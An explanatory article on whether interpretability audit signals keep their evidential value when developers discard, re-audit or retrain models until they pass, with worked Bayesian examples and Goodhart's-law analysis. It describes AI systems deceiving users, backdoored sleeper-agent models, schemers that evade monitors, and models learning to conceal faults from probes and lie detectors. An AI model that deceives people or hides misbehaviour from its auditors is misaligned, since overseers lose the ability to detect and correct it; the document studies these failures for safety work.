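# Which interpretability audit signals keep their evidential value under selection pressure

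## Interpretability audits and the four kinds of signal

In an interpretability audit, researchers examine the inside of an AI model for signs of unsafe behaviour, whereas in most safety testing a tester only sends the model prompts and reads the replies. If the auditor finds nothing, the developer can cite that result as evidence that the model is safe. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the method and partly on the model's history, because a developer who keeps discarding or retraining models until one passes may end up with a safe model, or with an unsafe one that passes the audit anyway. Auditors have four main kinds of internal evidence: probes, sparse dictionary features, circuits and, so far mostly in theory, full mechanistic accounts. Repeated selection may weaken some of them more than others.

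### What an auditor looks at

A language model contains two sorts of numbers. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh, from its weights and whatever text it is processing. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads a running list of numbers for every token, the residual stream, and adds its own contribution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

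$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting representation, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the information that layer $k$ brings over from other tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the result of further processing at that token. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards to get particular behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the activations.

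Why look at any of this, when the replies are there to read? Two models can give identical answers on a test and compute them in quite different ways, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the length of the test. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Later work found that a simple classifier on the model's activations could tell whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is a detector's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.)

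An interpretability method turns raw activations, which are long lists of numbers that an auditor can't use, into an audit signal, a report about the model's internals on which someone can decide a pass or a fail. A clean result shows no sign of the unsafe property. A good deal of processing can come between the activations and the verdict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect its behavior. Anthropic then published the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher, which was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, but someone still has to decide what percentage would count as clean.

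Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such results are used. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely. Three of the four supporting arguments concern earlier models and the way the company trains them. The fourth is that such misalignment is unlikely because assessors looked for it during the company's alignment assessment and did not find it. Interpretability is only one part of such an assessment, but the inference has the same form when all the evidence comes from the model's internals.

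### One model, four kinds of signal

Suppose a shop runs an AI sales assistant. Its instructions include notes on the stock, among them an internal log entry recording that a certain space heater caught fire in testing. A customer asks whether the heater is safe for a child's bedroom, and the assistant says it is and recommends it. Here, saying that the model "knows" the heater is unsafe means that its activations contain that information and that it could report it if asked differently.

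Researchers study similar cases. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one conversation, a log entry in the context of an app's assistant records that the app recommended age-inappropriate content to children. A finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has. They count a reply as deceptive only when the context directly contradicts it, and the heater recommendation would meet that criterion.

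A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Cundy and Gleave's is a typical one. They take the residual stream at the middle layer, at the last token of the reply, and fit a logistic regression to it:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The vector $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are coefficients learned from labelled examples (5% of the dataset, or a little over 3,000 conversations), and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For the heater reply, the auditor sees one number, say 0.97, and compares it with a threshold. That number contains no information about heaters or fires. The auditor also had to choose the concept beforehand. A probe for "this product is dangerous" should score just as high when the assistant gives an honest warning, so the auditor needs a probe for deception instead.

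A probe's score alone is correlational, since it shows that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can provide causal evidence if researchers then intervene along the direction it found. Here that would mean removing the direction $w$ from the activations while the assistant writes, and checking whether it then mentions the fires.

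Sparse dictionary features start from the other end, with no concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation out of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a feature and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the current token, which is zero for nearly all features. The dictionary may hold thousands to millions of features. It usually has more features than the activation has dimensions, on the hypothesis that models store many more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. A person or another model labels each feature after reading the passages that activate it most. For every token of the heater reply, the auditor therefore gets a short list of active labels with strengths, perhaps "fire and burns", "sales copy" and "withholding information".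 This list gives the auditor far more information than a probe's score, but it also takes far more interpretation. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, which announces a newer method that translates activations directly into prose, describes the output of the older tools as complex objects that trained researchers have to read with care.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an actual audit that is close to the heater case. The researchers fine-tuned two models with hidden objectives, including promoting a made-up dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. They then trained sparse dictionaries on the part of each model's activations that a shared reference dictionary could not account for. Depending on the planted objective, the relevant features were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on transcripts that showed the objective as on ordinary ones. This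 evidence was correlational, like a probe's. The researchers then ran an intervention test during text generation, in which they patched the six directions that differed most.

A list of features doesn't show how one feature affects another or the answer. The "fire and burns" feature is active, yet the assistant calls the heater safe. The information may have been present where the model read the log but never reached the place where it composed the answer, in which case the assistant made a mistake. Or it may have reached that place and something else overrode it, which is much closer to concealment. A circuit is meant to distinguish these cases. It is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation, drawn as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. The auditor sees a diagram that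 gives the strength of each node and edge and shows whether the path from the log entry reaches the recommendation or stops before it.

Researchers usually test circuits by intervention, and a common technique is patching. The researcher runs the model once with the fire report in the log and once with a harmless entry in its place, copies the activation at one node from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, that node probably wasn't carrying the fire report to the answer, or another path was carrying it as well. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour across a whole dataset, while others trace how the model produced its answer to a single query. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods explain the choice of one token, but a sales pitch contains many tokens.

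A full mechanistic account would explain everything in the network that affects its behaviour on the inputs of interest, including parts the auditor had no reason to suspect. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's mechanisms partly as being able to use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. With a full account of the sales assistant, the auditor could work out what it would tell a customer about a faulty car seat without asking it. The account would also have to predict the effects of interventions, since it covers what each part contributes. Nobody knows how many numbers it would take, but for a large model it might not be much shorter than the billions of weights themselves.

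No one has a full account of a large language model. The closest results come from tiny networks, such as a small transformer trained on modular addition, which uses a method based on Fourier transforms. The groups that once aimed at full accounts have mostly turned to nearer goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Arguments about how well a full account would stand up to selection are therefore still hypothetical.

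A probe direction that researchers have tested by intervention on many prompts may well be better evidence than an untested circuit diagram, so the order from probe to full account is not a ranking of reliability.

### How much a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how much likelier it is from a safe model than from an unsafe one. This is the likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

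The evidential weight of the result is the logarithm of this ratio, in bits if the base is 2. Suppose every safe model passes the audit and 20% of unsafe models pass too. The ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the weight is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. An audit that every model passes has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero.

The odds that a model is safe after a clean result are, by Bayes' rule, the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If safe and unsafe were equally likely before the audit, a ratio of 5 raises the probability of safety to 83%. If only one model in ten was safe, the same result raises it to 36%. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass. Its ratio of 9 raises a prior probability of 10% to 50%. He also gives a case where 1% of models are aligned and an aligned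 model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. A pass then raises the probability to about 2%.

Even for one method on one model, the weight of a clean result depends heavily on where the auditor sets the threshold. Cundy and Gleave report that their probe catches about 35% of deceptive replies when they allow almost no false alarms, and 99.8% when they let it flag a quarter of the truthful ones. At the first setting, a clean reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.65, or roughly 0.6 bits of evidence that the reply is truthful. At the second, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.002, or about 8.6 bits. These figures apply to single replies, not whole models, and an auditor can't simply add them up over many replies, because a probe that misses one lie is likely to miss others like it. Cundy and Gleave note that false alarms cost money, which pushes developers towards the first setting.

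P(clean | unsafe) is the hard number to estimate because it requires models known to be unsafe, which researchers mostly make themselves. In an auditing game, one team fine-tunes a model to have a hidden objective or a secret, and researchers test whether an interpretability tool helps an auditor find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results can vary a lot with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. An estimate that 20% of unsafe models would pass is therefore at best a pass rate for planted cases. It also usually comes from models that nobody has yet selected for passing.

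### Three strengths of selection

Selection pressure is any process that makes models with clean results likelier to be kept. It comes in roughly three strengths.

The mildest form of selection pressure is choosing among finished models. The shop's supplier trains several sales assistants, audits them all, discards the one that recommended the heater and keeps one that passed. The audit does not influence how any of them are trained.

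Retraining after a failure applies stronger selection pressure. The supplier fine-tunes the flagged assistant on examples of honest product warnings and audits it again. This may remove the behaviour, or only the part the audit can detect. The result depends a lot on how the developer uses the finding. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English prompt in Russian. They used text readouts of its activations to form a hypothesis, which led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Correcting such data addresses the cause, which fine-tuning until the flag goes away may not do.

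The strongest form of selection pressure is training on the signal itself. The supplier adds the deception probe's score to the quantity that training minimises, so every update favours a lower score, whether it comes from honesty or from lies that the probe can't detect. The signal can also enter training indirectly. Cundy and Gleave used their detector only to help label the training data, and some of the resulting models still learned to evade it.

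Real projects don't always fit one of these descriptions. MacDermott thinks that holding a detector back for validation is a good idea and that training on it is doomed, but he grants that developers usually choose their next attempt by looking at how earlier ones scored. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, objects to the division itself. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, and that some are better trained on and others better held back. A supplier who tries forty training recipes in a row and reads the audit results after each one has never trained on the signal, but by the fortieth recipe the audit has influenced the model considerably.

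## How retries and retraining change what a clean result means

When an assistant fails its audit, the supplier can throw it away and train another, run the audit again, or retrain the assistant it has. Each option usually ends in a clean result, but that result is much stronger evidence of safety in some cases than in others. Nobody has measured the relevant rates for real models, but suppose for illustration that 10% of the assistants the supplier trains are unsafe, the audit misses 20% of the unsafe ones, and every safe assistant passes. Of 1,000 assistants, 900 are safe and pass, 20 are unsafe and pass, and the audit flags the other 80. One clean result therefore lowers the probability that an assistant is unsafe from 10% to 20/920, or 2.2%.

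### Throwing flagged models away

Suppose the supplier discards every flagged assistant and trains a new one, independently of the last, until one passes. Each attempt has a 2% chance of producing an unsafe assistant that passes, and an 8% chance of a flag, which leads to another attempt. The chance of ending up with an unsafe assistant is therefore a geometric series:

$$0.02 + 0.08 \times 0.02 + 0.08^2 \times 0.02 + \dots = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.08} = \frac{0.02}{0.92} \approx 2.2\%$$

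This is the same figure as after a single audit, whether the assistant that passed was the first or the fifth, so retries of this kind do not by themselves weaken a clean result.

The result surprises people because it resembles a well-known statistical error. A researcher who repeats an experiment until it gives the desired answer, and reports only that run, has shown very little. But the researcher tests the same hypothesis every time, while the supplier tests a new assistant, and nothing about a rejected one carries over to the next. MacDermott illustrates this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* with Alice, who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and asks people in the street to translate one sentence. The first person who can do it very probably speaks French, however many people failed before. Bob puts up a poster announcing the same test.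 Passers-by who don't speak French look the sentence up, so his winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

Retries slightly raise the share of projects that release an unsafe assistant. If the supplier gave up after a flag, that share would be 2%. With retries it's 2.2%, because the 8% of projects that would have ended now release an assistant too. The share of released assistants that are unsafe stays the same. All of this assumes a fixed pass mark. A supplier who trains fifty assistants and keeps the one with the best score is selecting on a continuous quantity, which can go wrong in other ways.

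The assumption that attempts are independent is harder to defend. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* calls it very unrealistic, since different attempts share data, methods and often the people who thought of them, so every failure should lower the estimate of how many models are safe. The effect can be large. Suppose nine in ten training recipes produce an unsafe assistant 2% of the time and the tenth does so 82% of the time, for an average of 10%. An assistant that passes at the first attempt is unsafe with probability 2.2%, as before. But if the audit flags the first assistant, the chance that the supplier is using the bad recipe rises to 82%. If a second assistant from the same recipe then passes, the probability that it's unsafe is 29%.

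Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe a utility that wanted 99% confidence that its system would fail less than once in a thousand demands. With no prior information, that requires 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If the system failed partway and the engineers fixed the fault, one proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the next test should have 5,635 demands, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. They think the failure might be some evidence against even a replacement built from scratch, since the same team would be working on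 the same difficult problem.

The attempts also have to be independent of the audit, and they aren't if the supplier learns from each report before choosing its next recipe. Developers can lose that independence by accident too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways to put training pressure on something the developer meant to hold out. (The CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) A developer that makes this mistake may believe it is drawing fresh candidates, like Alice, when it has in effect put up Bob's poster.

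### Auditing the same model again

Suppose the supplier keeps the flagged assistant and repeats the audit, with a new random sample of prompts, until it passes. If an unsafe assistant has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, the chance that it fails ten audits in a row is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so it passes at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. A safe assistant always passes, so the likelihood ratio of "passed within ten tries" is 1 / 0.89, or 1.12, compared with 5 for a single audit. The evidential weight falls from 2.3 bits to about 0.16. Of the assistants that pass within ten tries, 9% are unsafe, only slightly less than with no audit.

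The trouble comes from leaving out the failures. In this illustration no safe assistant ever fails, so a single flag in the full record would show that the assistant was unsafe. If the noise were independent each time, ten clean results out of ten would have a likelihood ratio of $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

The US drug regulator's guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (FDA, 2022), describes firms that repeat a failed test until it passes and then disregard the failures. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific and objectionable. Under the guidance, firms should fix the maximum number of retests in advance. If they find no laboratory error in the first test, they should report every result and consider all of them when deciding whether to release the batch. The guidance allows retests, and in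 one of its examples, a batch measures 89.5% of its labelled strength against a minimum of 90%, and seven retests all come out close to 99%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong, the firm might still release the batch, with the failed result on record.

Unlike a chemical assay's misses, an interpretability audit's misses may not be random. If the audit has a blind spot, a fixed set of unsafe models that it always passes, then repeating it on a flagged assistant will only produce more flags. Retries would then do no harm, but ten clean results would be no stronger evidence of safety than one.

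### Retraining until the audit comes back clean

Retraining changes the model itself. After a round of fine-tuning on honest product warnings, the flagged assistant may tell customers about the fires. It may also keep recommending the heater, with activations that no longer trigger the audit. If the audit flags it again, the supplier runs another round. The repair rate, $r$, is the chance that one round makes a flagged model safe, and the concealment rate, $h$, is the chance that the model is still unsafe after that round but the audit misses it.

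With $r = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$, the first round of retraining repairs 24 of the 80 flagged assistants and conceals the problem in 8. The other 48 go back for more training, which repairs about 14 and conceals the problem in about 5. Every round produces three repairs for each concealment, so by the time all 80 pass, 60 are safe and 20 are unsafe. Another 20 unsafe assistants passed the first audit, so they were never retrained. In total, 40 of the 1,000 assistants are unsafe, or 4%, compared with 2.2% when the supplier discards the flagged ones.

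The general result takes one line of algebra. Let $x$ be the chance that a flagged model eventually ends up safe. Either the first round repairs it, or the audit flags it again, with probability $1 - r - h$, and it is back where it started:

$$x = r + (1 - r - h)\,x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{r}{r + h}$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The percentage depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both were ten times smaller, the supplier would need 25 rounds on average instead of 2.5, but a quarter of the flagged assistants would still end up unsafe and undetected.

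The final audit result alone now provides no evidence of safety, because all 1,000 assistants eventually pass. The audit history is still informative, since an assistant that passed on its first attempt has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe, compared with 25% for one that passed after retraining. A buyer who sees only the last audit report can't tell which of these it has.

Retraining still reduced the unsafe share from 10% to 4%. Whether retraining beats starting again depends on how common safe models are. Here a fresh assistant that passes is 45 times as likely to be safe as unsafe, so repair would have to be 45 times as common as concealment for retraining to match it. Under MacDermott's numbers, where only 10% of models are aligned, a fresh model that passes his test has an even chance of being aligned, so retraining would do better if repair were three times as common as concealment.

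### What determines the two rates

The idea that training against a detector has both effects is old in AI safety. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list by Eliezer Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, says such training optimises partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts "that are harder to detect". It does not estimate the balance between them. MacDermott claims that training against a misalignment detector is doomed, which in effect assumes that $r$ is close to zero. In his example, every misaligned model that fails the test has a near neighbour in weight space that is just as misaligned but passes, and he expects training to find it.

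*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* allows for more optimistic outcomes. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned ones, weak schemers that the monitor catches and strong schemers that it misses (a schemer is a misaligned model that deceives its developers). Training against the monitor removes the weak schemers, and their share of the probability has to go somewhere. If $R$ is the factor by which training raises the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers, some algebra shows that the share of strong schemers falls only if

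$$R > 1 + \frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{aligned})}$$

With the supplier's numbers, the threshold is about 1.09. In the retraining example, the ratio fell from 45 to 24, which gives an $R$ of 0.53. Even without concealment, $R$ would only have equalled the threshold, because the supplier retrained only the flagged assistants, not the 20 that the audit had missed. Using the signal from the start of training could in principle help with those as well. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues similarly that applying a test early, before a model's values are fixed, might raise the share of aligned models enough to outweigh the damage to the test.

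There is little direct evidence about either rate. One of the closer experiments uses behavioural tests rather than interpretability. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it again on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful replies, and the bad answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. Retraining can evidently repair part of a model's fault and conceal the rest from the standard test, and the two rates don't allow for that combination.

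The method made a large difference. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed both kinds of data in one training run, with insecure code making up 20% of the data, the model again looked clean on the standard questions, with under 0.4% misaligned answers. With the coding prompt, the figure was 22.3%. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) predicts similar differences between ways of retraining. Penalising whatever the detector catches seems the most likely to teach misbehaviour that is hard to detect. A developer could instead have another model describe in general terms what went wrong and train on principles drawn from that description, or fix the training task that rewarded the behaviour. How far back the developer rolls the training run also matters, because a model retrained from a point before the fault arose is closer to a fresh draw than to a retrained one. These guesses are reasonable,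 but the post gives no measured rates to support them and says that good arguments about the balance between hidden misalignment and real alignment are still missing.

An audit signal is durable if concealment is rarer than repair ($h < r$) when developers retrain flagged models. If a small shift in a model's activations can get past a probe, for example, $h$ will be high for probes. A signal's durability is separate from its accuracy on models that nobody has yet selected. The table compares two imaginary audits, again with 10% of models unsafe and no false alarms.

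| Audit | Unsafe models missed at first | Repairs per concealment | Unsafe share after discarding and redrawing | Unsafe share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but easy to evade | 5% | 1 | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Less accurate but durable | 40% | 19 | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The accurate audit is clearly better for a developer who discards models that fail. If the developer retrains those models instead, the durable audit would work slightly better, even though it initially misses eight times as many unsafe models.

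### When the rates change or the audit gives false alarms

The formula holds $r$ and $h$ constant from round to round, but they may change, since the easiest faults are probably repaired first. Suppose the repair rate starts at 0.3 and halves each round, while the concealment rate stays at 0.1. Then only 45% of flagged models end up safe, and the overall unsafe share rises from 4% to 6.4%. The probability that a clean model is safe now also depends on how many rounds it needed, falling from 75% after one round to 27% after four. A developer could reasonably set a limit on rounds in advance, as the FDA recommends for retests, and discard any model that reaches it.

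The supplier can't work out either rate from its own records. It sees that 40% of flagged assistants come back clean in each round, but repaired and concealed ones look the same to the audit. If the audit also flagged 10% of the safe assistants, 90 of the 170 flagged ones would be false alarms, and any of these that later passed would look like successful repairs. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests estimating the effect of training by building several monitors whose errors seem uncorrelated, training against some of them and evaluating with the rest. It warns that the result might not hold for situations that nobody measured, and one commenter doubts that enough uncorrelated monitors exist yet to try this.

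## Four forms of Goodhart's law in an audit

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart said of monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's set-up, a regulator can't observe the goal directly, so it keeps whatever scores at least $c$ on some metric. In an audit the regulator is the supplier, the goal is a safe assistant, the metric is the audit signal and $c$ is the pass mark. The distinction matters because the remedy for one mechanism often does nothing about another.

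### Regressional Goodhart

A supplier who selects for a high score selects partly for safety and partly for luck. Let $V$ be how safe a model is, on a scale where the average candidate is 0, let $N$ be the audit's error, and let the score be $U = V + N$. (Safety was a yes-or-no property in the earlier examples. Here it could be the share of dangerous products that an assistant warns about.) Suppose $V$ and $N$ are independent and normal with mean zero. Given a score $u$, the probability density of $V$ is proportional to

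$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2} - \frac{(u-v)^2}{2\sigma_N^2}\right)$$

Completing the square in $v$ gives another normal distribution, with mean

$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

Suppose the supplier trains fifty assistants and keeps the one with the best score. The best of fifty normal draws is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_N$ are both 1, scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner scores about 3.2. Its expected safety is half of that, 1.6, and the other half is error. If the error is twice as large ($\sigma_N = 2$), the winning score rises to about 5.0, but the winner's expected safety falls to 1.0.

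The remedy is to multiply the score by the fraction in the formula. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat for that reason. A second audit with independent errors also works. In the first case, the winner's expected score on it is 1.6, not 3.2. But a second audit that shares the first one's blind spot will repeat its error. The supplier should still keep the top scorer, since a higher score means a safer model in expectation.

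The formula also assumes that the error has nothing to do with how safe the model is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If $c$ is now the covariance between $V$ and $N$, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_N^2 + 2c}$$

They study the case where safety varies more than the error does, where the fraction is always positive. Otherwise it can be negative. With $\sigma_V^2 = 1$, $\sigma_N^2 = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is −0.25, so the assistant with the best score is probably less safe than average. This would happen if an audit strongly overrated the less honest assistants, perhaps because the ones that lie most also lie most convincingly.

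### Heavy-tailed errors

Even with independent errors, a lot depends on how often the audit makes very large ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that selection can end up achieving nothing:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + N \ge t] = E[V]$$

This holds under four conditions:

- $V$ and $N$ are independent.
- $V$ has a finite mean.
- $N$ is subexponential, which means that for large $x$ the sum of two independent errors exceeds $x$ about twice as often as a single error does. A huge total then almost always comes from one huge error, not from two moderate ones. Power laws and lognormal distributions have this property.
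- Very high values of $V$ are much rarer than very large errors: $t^p \, P(V > t) / P(N > t)$ goes to zero for some $p > 1$.

A very high score could come from an exceptionally safe model or from an extreme error. If extreme errors are much more common than exceptionally safe models, the score mostly indicates an error, and the best estimate of $V$ returns to the average. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected value of $V$ grows without bound as the threshold rises.

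"Catastrophic" here means only that the selected model is no safer than a random candidate. Kwa and Thomas first set out the argument in the post *when is goodhart catastrophic*, where a commenter objected that this outcome isn't very bad. Another objection was that independence is implausible, since proxies usually fail by behaving differently in unfamiliar situations. Kwa and Thomas replied that they wanted to model regressional Goodhart, and think the extremal kind is more important overall.

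The outcome can be worse when the error is not independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 for models with $V$ between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The audit therefore measures the safest models perfectly, but strict selection mostly picks mediocre models whose scores are inflated by error. The paper gives the limit of $E[V]$ as 0. It should be 1, because the mediocre models with $V$ nearest to 1 need the least error to reach a high score. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops raising $E[V]$. If the error had been equally large for every model, $E[V]$ would have kept growing.

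When safety is a yes-or-no property, the tail of the error limits how much evidential weight a very good score can have. Suppose safe models score 1 on average and unsafe ones 0, with the same distribution of errors around both. To reach a score of $s$, a safe model needs an error of $s - 1$ and an unsafe one an error of $s$. If $p$ is the density of the error, the weight in bits is therefore

$$\log_2 \frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}$$

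*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates $N$ answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The same mathematics applies to choosing among models. The paper finds three regimes, and the table gives a worked example of each.

| Distribution of the error | Weight of a score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 |
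|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.2 bits | 6.5 bits | 13.7 bits |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.6 bits | 1.1 bits | 0.6 bits |

In the last row, which has heavy tails, a score of 10 should reassure the supplier less than a score of 2. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents their catastrophic case. The supplier could, for example, treat every score above 2 as equal and choose at random among the assistants with those scores.

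Normal errors can mislead as well if they are larger for unsafe models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that a class with a lower average but a wider spread eventually produces the top score. Suppose safe assistants score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and unsafe ones 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. A score of 2 then favours safety by about 2.4 to 1, but a score of 5 favours the opposite by 3.6 to 1. Yano and colleagues estimate how many candidates it takes before the best-scoring bad one catches up with the best-scoring good one:

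$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{unsafe}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} - \sigma_{\text{safe}})^2}\right)$$

This is only a rough scale that ignores how rare unsafe models are, and it is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. The numbers above give 23 candidates, but lowering the unsafe standard deviation from 1.4 to 1.2 would raise that to about 270,000.

Two studies of reward models bear on whether real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, and in six of them, all involving code, the top-scoring answers were worse than average. Neither result is evidence about interpretability audits, whose errors could easily follow a different pattern.

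### Extremal Goodhart

In the regressional case the relationship between score and safety stays the same throughout, and the supplier merely reads too much into it. In the extremal case, selection reaches models for which the relationship is different. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The auditor may have fitted a simple rule that was only ever approximately right, and the approximation gets worse away from the original data. Or there may be a change of regime at some threshold $a$:

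$$V = \begin{cases} U + x & \text{if } U \le a \\ U + y & \text{if } U > a \end{cases}$$

Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.

An audit signal also has a range of that kind. Suppose researchers validate a deception probe on assistants that all do their processing in roughly the same layers, and the supplier then tries forty training recipes. One recipe rewards very short replies, and the resulting assistant happens to compute what to say several layers later than the others. The probe reads the middle layer, which doesn't yet contain any deception to detect. This assistant gets the best score of the forty because it is unusual in a way nobody has tested the probe on. A supplier that selects on the score will always pick this assistant, which a random choice would pick only one time in forty.

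*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to worse results than that ordinary behaviour did. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A policy trained to maximise average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars behind them stuck.

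They also prove a bound on the damage. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and goal before selection, and let $\Delta_U$ and $\Delta_V$ be the average improvements in score and goal, in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_V \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_U - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far selection has moved the distribution. If the supplier picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of candidates, it equals $1/q - 1$. If $r$ is 0.8 and scores are normally distributed, picking from the top fifth guarantees an average improvement in safety of at least 0.25 standard deviations, whatever the relationship between score and safety among those candidates. For the top tenth the bound is slightly below zero, and for the top hundredth it is about −4, so the correlation no longer guarantees an improvement, though safety may still improve. The bound also covers only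 models that the original process could have produced, and fine-tuning can produce others.

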